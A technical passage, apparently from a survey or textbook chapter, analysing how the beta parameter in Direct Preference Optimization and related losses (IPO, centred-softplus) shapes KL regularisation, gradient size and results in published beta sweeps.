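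A central objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) is that the KL penalty restrains the policy less as preferences approach unanimity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference for A over B requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the KL coefficient.

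Although unanimous populations may be rare, the labels recorded for a pair are often unanimous because there are so few of them. Azar and colleagues consider a pair with only a few labels and a true preference for response A of 80%. If three annotators judge the pair independently, all three choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). If there is only one label, the record is always unanimous, and it favours the worse response a fifth of the time. At β = 0.1, the true preference would give a target of Δ = 13.9, whereas a unanimous record gives no finite target.

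RLHF fits the same Bradley-Terry model, so in principle it has the same problem, but Azar and colleagues argue that its separate reward model protects it in practice. Developers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit unanimous labels and assign finite rewards, so the KL penalty still works. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation and warns that DPO may converge to deterministic responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) likewise finds "few natural brakes" in the DPO objective against degenerate policies for some kinds of preference data.

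Azar and colleagues propose IPO as the remedy and derive it from a more general objective. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let μ be the distribution that supplies the comparison responses. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

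where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. (Azar and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient.) With $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as that of RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to it, as much as raising one from 50% to 91%.

IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, which cannot exceed 1. The optimal policy then satisfies

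$$\Delta = \frac{p(A \succ \mu) - p(B \succ \mu)}{\beta},$$

where $p(A \succ \mu)$ is the average preference for A over responses drawn from μ. Suppose μ draws A and B equally often and everyone prefers A. Against μ, A wins 75% of comparisons, because half of them set A against itself and count as 50%. B wins 25%. The difference is 0.5, which gives a target of Δ = 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1.

For a pair with any other level of agreement, the same calculation gives βΔ = p − 0.5.

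| Annotators who prefer A | DPO target for βΔ | IPO target for βΔ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5 |

If annotators prefer A 75% of the time but the only recorded label says A, IPO's target is twice as far from the reference policy as it should be. At β = 0.1, DPO's target goes from 11 nats to infinity. The trade-off for IPO's robustness is a weaker response to strong preferences, with nearly the same target for 95% as for 100%. IPO's target is also much closer to the reference policy than DPO's at the same beta, so comparisons of the two methods at equal beta should allow for this difference.

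For training on recorded pairs, the objective reduces to a squared error around the target for unanimous labels,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

If a pair appears several times with conflicting labels, the average of these losses is lowest at the smaller targets in the table. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again when Δ exceeds its target, so gradient descent moves the policy back.

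Papers scale this target differently. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) follows Azar and colleagues in using 1/(2β), while Rafailov and colleagues (2024) use 1/β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes 1/β the KL coefficient, so a larger beta allows more movement and the target is β/2. With β = 0.1, these targets are 5, 10 and 0.05 nats respectively.

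### Responses outside the dataset

Even a finite target for Δ limits KL divergence only if Δ determines the policy. Azar and colleagues prove that their loss, IPO, has a unique minimum if the compared responses cover everything the reference policy can produce. *Preference as Reward* argues that in practice there are almost never enough constraints to make the optimal policy unique, so the KL regularisation fails for IPO as well.

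Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons: one annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. It has no comparisons involving $y_3$. Because the two labels contradict each other, the DPO loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the loss, but so does one that puts practically all its probability on $y_3$ and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

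Suppose the reference policy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and training produces (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s has not changed, so Δ is still 0 and the DPO loss is still log 2, whatever the value of beta. But the KL divergence from the reference policy has risen from 0 to 1.76 nats, which the original reinforcement-learning objective would penalise by 1.76 times the KL coefficient.

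The same freedom exists when annotators have a real preference. With the same reference policy, a 75% preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ at β = 1 requires the policy to make $y_1$ three times as likely as $y_2$. The policies (0.675, 0.225, 0.10) and (0.075, 0.025, 0.90) both satisfy this and have equal loss, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.12 and 1.77 nats. Raising β to 2 lowers the required ratio to about 1.7 to 1 but still doesn't constrain the probability of $y_3$.

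For a general dataset, let $v$ be the vector of log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every possible response to every prompt. Each preference pair becomes a row of a matrix $Q$, with +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The product $Qv$ then contains the Δ of every pair, and the loss depends on $v$ only through $\beta Qv$. Adding any vector in the null space of $Q$ to $v$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Multiplying $Q$ by beta doesn't change its null space, so this is true whatever the choice of beta.

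Rafailov and colleagues (2024) prove that infinitely many minima of the loss put probability on responses absent from the data if two conditions hold. Some change within the null space must involve only responses in the data, and each prompt must have at least one response that is not in the data. The second condition holds for almost any prompt. They describe the first as harder to satisfy and give contradictory labels as an example that satisfies it. But the first condition is easier to meet than they suggest, because lowering the log-probability of all of a prompt's responses in the data by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. Contradictory labels are still useful because they give the DPO loss a finite minimum.

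A proof that bad minima exist doesn't show that training reaches them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem in which a policy makes a short series of choices among three actions, much as a language model chooses tokens. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on the preferred sequence and then trained it on a single preference pair. With DPO, SLiC and even IPO, which has a finite target, the probability of both sequences in the pair fell and substantial probability moved to sequences outside the data.

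RLHF samples from the policy during training and measures KL divergence on those samples, so if the policy drifts towards $y_3$, $y_3$ appears in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO and the other offline methods that *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses take no such samples, so their losses cannot reflect the drift.

Two related papers question whether DPO interpolates properly between the reference policy and human preferences, as its beta suggests it should. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies shortcomings in how existing DPO methods interpolate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports controlled tests with known true preferences, in which DPO-style regularisation converged to degenerate solutions under some conditions. It proposes losses that regularise the policy explicitly, without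 an implicit reward.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The null-space problem arises because the data leave the policy too much freedom, but a network can also have too little. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each response independently, whereas a network's parameters affect many responses at once. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO converges to in that case. It assumes unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so noisy labels and missing pairs don't affect its results.

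For a given network and beta, only some reward functions can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the true reward is one of them, DPO finds it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that otherwise DPO finds the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the dataset includes, even when every comparison is sound.

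They prove that this can make the policy worse than the reference. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0 it equals the reference policy, which produces each response a third of the time and earns an average reward of 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

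Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators prefer the first, whose reward is 1 unit higher, so DPO sets βθ = 1, which gives θ = 1/β. But this also lowers the probability of the best response, as the following calculation shows.

| β | θ | Probability of the best response | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 1.00 | 0 |
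| 10 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 0 | just under 1.00 | 1.10 |

A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference but doesn't reverse the direction in which the policy moves. At these settings, raising beta from 1 to 10 limits the damage. At β = 0.1, the average reward recovers only because the policy almost always gives the first response, which has a reward of 1.

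Gopalan and colleagues show that for large beta, the shift in the network's parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/β. To a first approximation, the set of expressible rewards depends on the reference policy and on how the network's parameters influence its outputs, not on beta. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the same policy in the right direction, to about θ = −0.05 at β = 10. So would DPO if most comparisons were between the first and second responses.

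The example has one parameter and extremely imbalanced data, so it shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is in large networks. To get such evidence, Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds a learnable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty confines the offsets to directions that, to a first approximation, would not change the RLHF solution. Training on UltraFeedback improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at ranking RewardBench 2 response pairs by 14% with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

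AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of a network, or only a small low-rank adapter in that block, as one would expect if limited capacity were the cause. But AuxDPO's per-response offsets could also absorb errors in individual labels, so the gains don't by themselves show misspecification.

### Why training usually stays near the reference

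In practice, a minimum at infinity does little harm if the policy never gets far towards it. Training starts at the reference policy, uses small learning rates and usually lasts for only a few passes through the data. Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to curb the overfitting they describe.

The starting point also matters for responses outside the dataset. If the policy has a separate logit for each response, a gradient descent step on the DPO loss raises the logit of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. With the contradictory labels of the three-response example, the two gradients cancel at the reference policy, so training that starts there never moves towards $y_3$, even though doing so would not increase the loss.

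A language model lacks this protection because its responses share parameters. Changing the weights to make a rejected response less likely also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair, as happened in the toy problem of Rafailov and colleagues. Their language-model experiments still give the practical reply some support. After one pass through the Reddit TL;DR data, the final KL divergence clearly depended on beta for DPO, IPO and SLiC, and IPO generally ended closer to the reference policy than the other two at the same beta.

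When training stops after one epoch, the policy's distance from the reference depends on the learning rate, number of steps and starting point as well as beta. The same beta may allow a much greater distance in a longer run. With a fixed learning rate, KL divergence may not fall steadily as beta rises, because beta also multiplies the gradient and a very small value barely moves the policy.

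## Beta as a multiplier on the training step

Beta multiplies the gradient because it sits inside the logistic function of the DPO loss. Written out, the loss for one pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, and differentiating it with respect to Δ brings beta to the front:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

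Because the derivative is negative, a step that lowers the loss raises Δ. The size of the derivative, $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is the pair's weight in the training step. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call β the "scale" and σ(−βΔ) the "saturation". The saturation factor is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the opposite of the recorded choice, so the pair's weight falls as the probability of the recorded choice rises.

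At the start of training, Δ = 0 and σ(0) = 1/2, so the derivative is −β/2 for every pair. Its magnitude is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.5.

To get from Δ to the network's weights, multiply by the gradient of Δ with respect to those weights, and let $g$ be the length of that gradient. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η, one step on a pair changes Δ by approximately

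$$\eta\, g^2\, \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

Beta and the learning rate appear here as a product. Doubling either one doubles the first step.

### When a larger beta strengthens the pull

Later in training the two factors work against each other, because a larger beta raises the scale but makes the saturation factor shrink sooner. To see which effect wins, hold Δ fixed and differentiate the pull with respect to beta:

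$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big] = \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[1-\beta\Delta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

The sign depends only on the bracket, which is positive while βΔσ(βΔ) is below 1. The product reaches 1 at βΔ ≈ 1.28, where the implicit reward gives the recorded preference a probability of 78%. Raising beta strengthens the pull below this point and weakens it above. For a wrongly ranked pair, where Δ is negative, raising beta always strengthens the pull.

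| Δ (nats) | Pull at β = 0.01 | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0053 | 0.073 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | almost 0 |

At Δ = 0, the gradient weight is proportional to beta. By Δ = 50, lower betas give larger weights, and only the lowest beta keeps nearly its original weight.

Unlike changing β, multiplying a pair's loss by a fixed weight changes the scale but not the saturation factor. He et al. prove that no set of fixed weights can reproduce a set of different betas. For example, a weight of 10 at β = 0.01 gives the same initial pull as β = 0.1, but at Δ = 50 the weighted pair's pull is 56 times as strong as the pull at β = 0.1.

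### A sweep in which the lowest betas moved the policy least

In an August 2026 preprint, Kruzhilov tested how the multiplier affects a whole training run. He trained Qwen3-4B on about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 for six epochs, using plain SGD at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and updating only low-rank adapters. He varied only beta and repeated the main runs with several random seeds.

The first logged gradients matched the formula. Their average size was proportional to beta to within about 2% across a 20-fold range.

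Lowering beta did not always leave the policy further from the reference, contrary to the usual reading of beta as a KL penalty. The final distance rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but fell to 0.04 at β = 0.0005. The seeds differed by roughly 0.01, so chance does not explain the reversal.

In a denser sweep, the peak fell between β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003. The last column below comes from a model of when training stops, which the next subsection derives.

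| β | KL per token (nats) | Mean Δ on held-out pairs (nats) | Modelled stopping point Δ* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 reached almost the same mean Δ, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of nearly three. Kruzhilov therefore does not claim a general law connecting mean Δ to KL divergence.

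### The stopping model

Kruzhilov explains the peak by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the pull falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for several things at once: noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the pull equal to τ gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 1+e^{\beta\Delta} = \frac{\beta}{\tau} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

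This is positive only when β > 2τ. If β ≤ 2τ, the initial pull of β/2 is at or below the tolerance τ, so in the model the policy never moves away from the reference. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

The position of the peak follows from the 1.28 threshold. At a given Δ, the pull is strongest when beta is 1.28/Δ, where it equals 0.278/Δ. No beta can therefore keep the pull above τ beyond Δ = 0.278/τ. The beta that reaches this limit is 1.28 divided by 0.278/τ, or about 4.6τ. Differentiating Δ* with respect to beta gives the same answer.

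With τ = 0.0006, approximately the value for this sweep, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is at β = 0.0028. The stopping points are

- 424 nats at β = 0.002, since log(2.33)/0.002 = 424;
- 275 nats at β = 0.01, since log(15.7)/0.01 = 275;
- 51 nats at β = 0.1, since log(165.7)/0.1 = 51.

The loss depends on the product βΔ*, which rises from 0.85 to 5.1 over these three values. A tenfold increase in beta therefore cuts the distance by less than a factor of ten on the falling side of the curve.

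Kruzhilov obtained τ from the position of the measured peak, so the model necessarily matches that position. A second estimate of τ, fitted to the shape of the mean Δ curve, was 0.00064, but it uses the same runs and needs a free factor of 0.35 to make the heights match. He describes the agreement as a check of internal consistency.

The model fits less well at the low end of the sweep. It predicts no movement at β = 0.001, but the measured KL divergence there was 0.35 nats per token, more than at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov attributes movement inside the dead zone to noise and finite samples. His own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that these runs were slow. While βΔ is small, each SGD step adds about ηg²β/2 to Δ, so a whole run adds $\beta g^2 H/2$, where $H$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. He estimates $g$ at about 250 early in training and $H$ at 0.91. Without needing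 a tolerance, this calculation gives 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, and the measured means were 16 and 28. The match is rougher than it looks, because $g$ comes from runs at other betas and grows during training.

A fixed training length can also produce a peak by itself. If $g$ stays constant and training ends after a set number of steps, the step equation gives a Δ that rises with beta and then falls, with its maximum at βΔ = 2. The sweep is therefore good evidence that distance can rise with beta, but much weaker evidence that training stalls at a tolerance. The difference matters in practice because more epochs will keep increasing Δ in a slow run but not in a stalled one.

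On either account, a lower learning rate moves the peak to a higher beta, as does a shorter run if length is what limits training. In this setup, the common choice of β = 0.1 is far past the peak, where raising beta does bring the policy closer to the reference.

### How AdamW hides the multiplier

Most language-model training uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If every gradient contains a factor of beta, the rescaling nearly removes it. Write a parameter's gradient as $\beta h$, and let $m$ and $v$ be running averages of $h$ and $h^2$. The gradient-driven part of the AdamW step is then

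$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/\beta}.$$

The constant ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, prevents division by zero. Beta affects the size of the step only through the term ε/β, which matters only when beta is near or below $\epsilon/\sqrt{v}$. When beta equals $\epsilon/\sqrt{v}$, the step is half its full size.

Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from training logs. At the start of training, it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on Anthropic HH. As gradients grew during training, the thresholds fell to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, respectively. A β of 0.01 would be about 15,000 times the starting threshold for the UltraFeedback run, so changing beta within the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 barely alters the first steps. Both a larger ε and gradient clipping raise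 the threshold.

The slowdown returned at extremely small betas. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW for six epochs at four values of beta. The loss stayed near log 2 and the KL divergence stayed near zero at 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, while the model clearly learned at 10⁻³. Mamba-2 showed the same pattern on Anthropic HH.

The formula only partly accounts for this. At β = 10⁻⁶, with a threshold of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, it predicts an initial step about 40% smaller than normal, and the step approaches its normal size as training goes on. That reduction is hardly enough to keep a policy at the reference for six epochs. The formula may underestimate the effect because it uses a root-mean-square gradient, and most parameters have smaller gradients than that and lose more of their step. Nobody would choose a beta this low for ordinary DPO, so the experiment is mainly useful as a check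 on the mechanism.

AdamW removes only a factor that all the gradients share. Runs with β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 therefore begin with steps of almost equal size, but by Δ = 10 the saturation factor is 0.27 in the first and 0.007 in the second. AdamW partly offsets a decline that is common to all pairs, but within a batch, pairs with a large βΔ still contribute less than the others. Under AdamW, a larger beta in the usual range should therefore make training slow down earlier without making it start faster.

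### Why equal losses can hide different policies

The loss depends only on βΔ, so two SGD runs can reach the same loss at different values of Δ if one has a lower beta and a proportionally higher learning rate.

Suppose one run uses β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 10⁻³, and another uses β = 0.02 with 5 × 10⁻⁴. The product ηβ is the same in both, so Δ initially grows at the same rate. The second run has twice the βΔ at first, and its loss falls faster. But it also saturates sooner, which lets the first run catch up in βΔ. Both runs slow sharply at about the same βΔ, because that is the only quantity affecting the step size in Δ that can differ between them. At that point their losses are about equal, and the first run has about twice the Δ. This argument is approximate because it treats $g$ as constant and equal in the two runs.

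Kruzhilov compared pairs of runs matched in this way. The table below gives the figures after six epochs, with the lower-beta run first in each cell.

| Dataset and model | β | Validation loss | KL per token (nats) | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.521 / 0.522 | 0.814 / 0.278 | 2.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.662 / 0.659 | 0.721 / 0.116 | 6.2 |
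| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.583 / 0.585 | 0.085 / 0.008 | 10 |
| Anthropic HH, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 0.661 / 0.659 | 4.06 / 1.33 | 3.1 |

The KL ratio can exceed the ratio of the betas because, close to the reference policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in log-probabilities. By that rule, doubling Δ would quadruple the divergence, and tripling Δ would increase it ninefold. The increases in the two UltraFeedback rows are somewhat smaller.

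The ratio of 10 on HelpSteer3 is less reliable because it comes from one seed and has a very small denominator. The denominator is so small that the sampling estimate of the same run's KL divergence was slightly negative after the first epoch, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. On Anthropic HH, the losses differed by up to 0.03 early on and came together only near the end.

Kruzhilov also measured quality for the first pair of runs, which he repeated with four seeds. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 62.4% at β = 0.02 and 48.6% at β = 0.01. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was the judge, so these scores aren't comparable with published ones that use GPT-4 Turbo. The β = 0.02 run also scored about 2 points higher on IFEval. Validation loss gave no reason to choose it over the β = 0.01 run.

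### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by beta, after subtracting log 2 so that its starting value is zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}\right) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\log 2}{\beta}.$$

He calls this the centred-softplus loss, after the softplus function $\log(1+e^x)$. For a fixed positive beta, subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number cannot change which policy minimises the loss. The derivative with respect to Δ becomes −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start of training for any beta.

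Beta then controls only how soon the pull saturates, and the learning rate alone controls the size of the first step. Applying the stopping model to this loss gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau},$$

which always falls as beta rises. The dead zone and the peak both disappear, at least in the model.

As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2. The pull is then 1/2 at every Δ, so the loss has no minimum, and only the learning rate, the length of training and similar limits restrict how far the policy moves. The standard DPO loss, by contrast, is a constant log 2 at β = 0, so a model cannot learn from it. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs with AdamW, training with the −Δ/2 loss worked but was less stable than training at any positive beta. As beta approaches infinity, the loss approaches max(−Δ, 0), which penalises only wrongly ranked pairs.

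Under SGD, a centred-softplus run at learning rate βη takes the same steps as a standard run at η, so the new loss only rescales the learning rate. The measurements are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, the centred-softplus counterparts of the two runs above scored 49.4% and 63.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, within about one point of the originals. On HelpSteer3, over eight seeds, the new loss scored 55.5% and the standard one 54.7%, and none of the nine metrics in that comparison showed a statistically significant difference. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new loss beats a well-tuned standard one.

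The centred-softplus loss gives more informative logged values, however. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, its final training values were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, where the standard losses had coincided. These more informative logs are most of the new loss's benefit with AdamW at ordinary betas, because dividing every gradient by the same number leaves AdamW's steps almost unchanged. Switching needs more care with SGD, because keeping the old learning rate at β = 0.1 would make every step ten times as large.

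Beta also affects the size of the training step in other direct alignment algorithms, but whether lowering it makes the step smaller or larger can depend on how a paper writes the loss. Any loss of the form $g(\beta\Delta)$ has a derivative with respect to $\Delta$ that is proportional to beta at the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$. For example, IPO written as $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$ has an initial derivative of $-2\beta$. If IPO is instead written as $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, the initial derivative is $-1/\beta$, so lowering beta makes the first SGD step larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two derivatives are −0.2 and −10.

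### Is a larger beta conservative or aggressive?

Published advice conflicts on whether a lower beta makes updates stronger or weaker. Wolfe writes in the tutorial *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* that at lower values "the model is updated more aggressively". By contrast, He et al. write that larger values enforce stronger updates and that smaller ones give "softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference distribution".

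Wolfe's advice is right about the optimal policy, which is further from the reference when beta is lower. Runs that get reasonably close to their optimum, or that lie on the falling side of a curve like the HelpSteer3 one, also end up further away with a lower beta. The advice should also hold for most practical DPO, which uses AdamW and a beta of 0.01 or more. As a literal statement about individual updates, it is wrong for the early steps of SGD, where a lower beta makes each update smaller. It also fails for the whole run when beta is so low that training ends before the policy has moved far.

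The first half of He and colleagues' statement is right about the gradient, as long as βΔ is below 1.28. It is most useful in the setting they wrote it for, where each pair in the dataset has its own beta. A pair with a higher beta gets a larger share of the early updates, and AdamW does not cancel this, because the factor differs between pairs. When all pairs share one beta under AdamW, "stronger updates" is wrong in the usual range, because a higher beta leaves the first steps nearly the same size and tends to make later ones weaker.

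A smaller beta raises the ideal Δ, so "tighter anchoring" is a mistaken description of its effect on the objective. For a 75% preference, the ideal Δ is 3.7 nats at β = 0.3 and 37 nats at β = 0.03, the two ends of the range that He and colleagues use. A low beta did keep the policy near the reference at the bottom of the HelpSteer3 sweep, but only because the steps were small, and a higher learning rate would have removed this effect.

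The same two betas show how a high beta can pull strongly on a pair at first and still limit how far it moves. At Δ = 0, the pair with β = 0.3 receives ten times the pull of the pair with β = 0.03. The two pulls are equal at a Δ of about 10 nats, and above that the low-beta pair receives the stronger pull.

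## How the best beta varies with data, model and training recipe

The original paper's default of β = 0.1 became the usual choice in published recipes. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two open chat models from 2023, used it, and papers from 2026 still call it the standard value. In sweeps that score the trained model on a task, the best value for DPO is often different, and ranges from 0.003 to 5.

### Sweeps on UltraFeedback

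Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether a beta of 0.1 suited the models whose use had made it popular. They followed Zephyr's recipe of three epochs on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the supervised fine-tuned models behind Zephyr (Mistral-7B) and Tulu 2. They later added a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores in per cent.

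| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | not tried | not tried | degenerate output |

The two larger models did best at a tenth and a fifth of the default beta. Scores fell quickly below the best value. Tulu-2-7B lost 2.6 points between 0.02 and 0.01, and its output broke down completely at 0.005. However, similar scores in later work have standard errors of up to about 0.85 points, so Mistral-7B's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are effectively tied, and the Qwen2-1.5B scores are weak evidence for ranking the beta values.

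Liu, Liu and Cohan held the learning rate fixed, so 0.1 might have done better with a different one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned beta and the learning rate together. They tried six betas from 0.001 to 0.1, each with three or four learning rates, for one epoch. The best DPO beta was below the default of 0.1 in all four settings. On UltraFeedback it was 0.01 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. On the Reddit TL;DR summaries it was 0.05 for Llama 3.2 3B.

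With Mistral 7B, a beta of 0.005 was best for Gorbatovski and colleagues but clearly too low for Liu, Liu and Cohan. Both groups started from a model fine-tuned on UltraChat and used UltraFeedback pairs, but Liu, Liu and Cohan trained for about 6,000 updates (three epochs in batches of 32) and Gorbatovski and colleagues for about 480 (one epoch in batches of 128). A shorter run gives the policy less time to move towards an optimum far from the reference, so a lower beta is probably tolerable. This comparison can't prove it, because Liu, Liu and Cohan evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which may have come well before the end of training.

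### Better ranking, worse writing

Liu, Liu and Cohan also measured in two ways how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly. Reward accuracy is the usual pair-ranking accuracy, which depends on the sign of Δ. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model itself gives the preferred response the higher probability.

| β | Policy accuracy, Mistral-7B | Policy accuracy, Tulu-2-7B | Reward accuracy, Mistral-7B | Reward accuracy, Tulu-2-7B |
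|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 43.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 53.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

Policy accuracy rises steadily as beta falls, because lower betas allow a larger Δ and so reverse more of the pairs that the reference policy ranks the wrong way round, which are more than half of the total. If the reference policy gives the rejected response 30 nats more log-probability than the preferred one, the trained policy reverses that order only when Δ exceeds 30. With a Δ of 11, the target for a 75% preference at β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the policy still ranks it wrongly.

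At β = 0.005, Mistral-7B had its highest policy accuracy, 70.4%, although its AlpacaEval score had dropped to 12.36. The mismatch was starker for Tulu-2-7B, where choosing beta by policy accuracy would have selected the worst model in the sweep, which could no longer write usable answers. Policy accuracy measures only how a model scores pairs of finished texts, not how well it writes when it has to sample an answer token by token.

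Liu, Liu and Cohan compared the trained and reference policies token by token on the validation set to find out what went wrong at low beta. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, with very large changes for a small share of the vocabulary, and that share grew as beta fell. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, lost the most probability. A model that is less likely to produce this token writes longer answers, and at β = 0.01 Mistral-7B's answers were on average 75% longer than before DPO.

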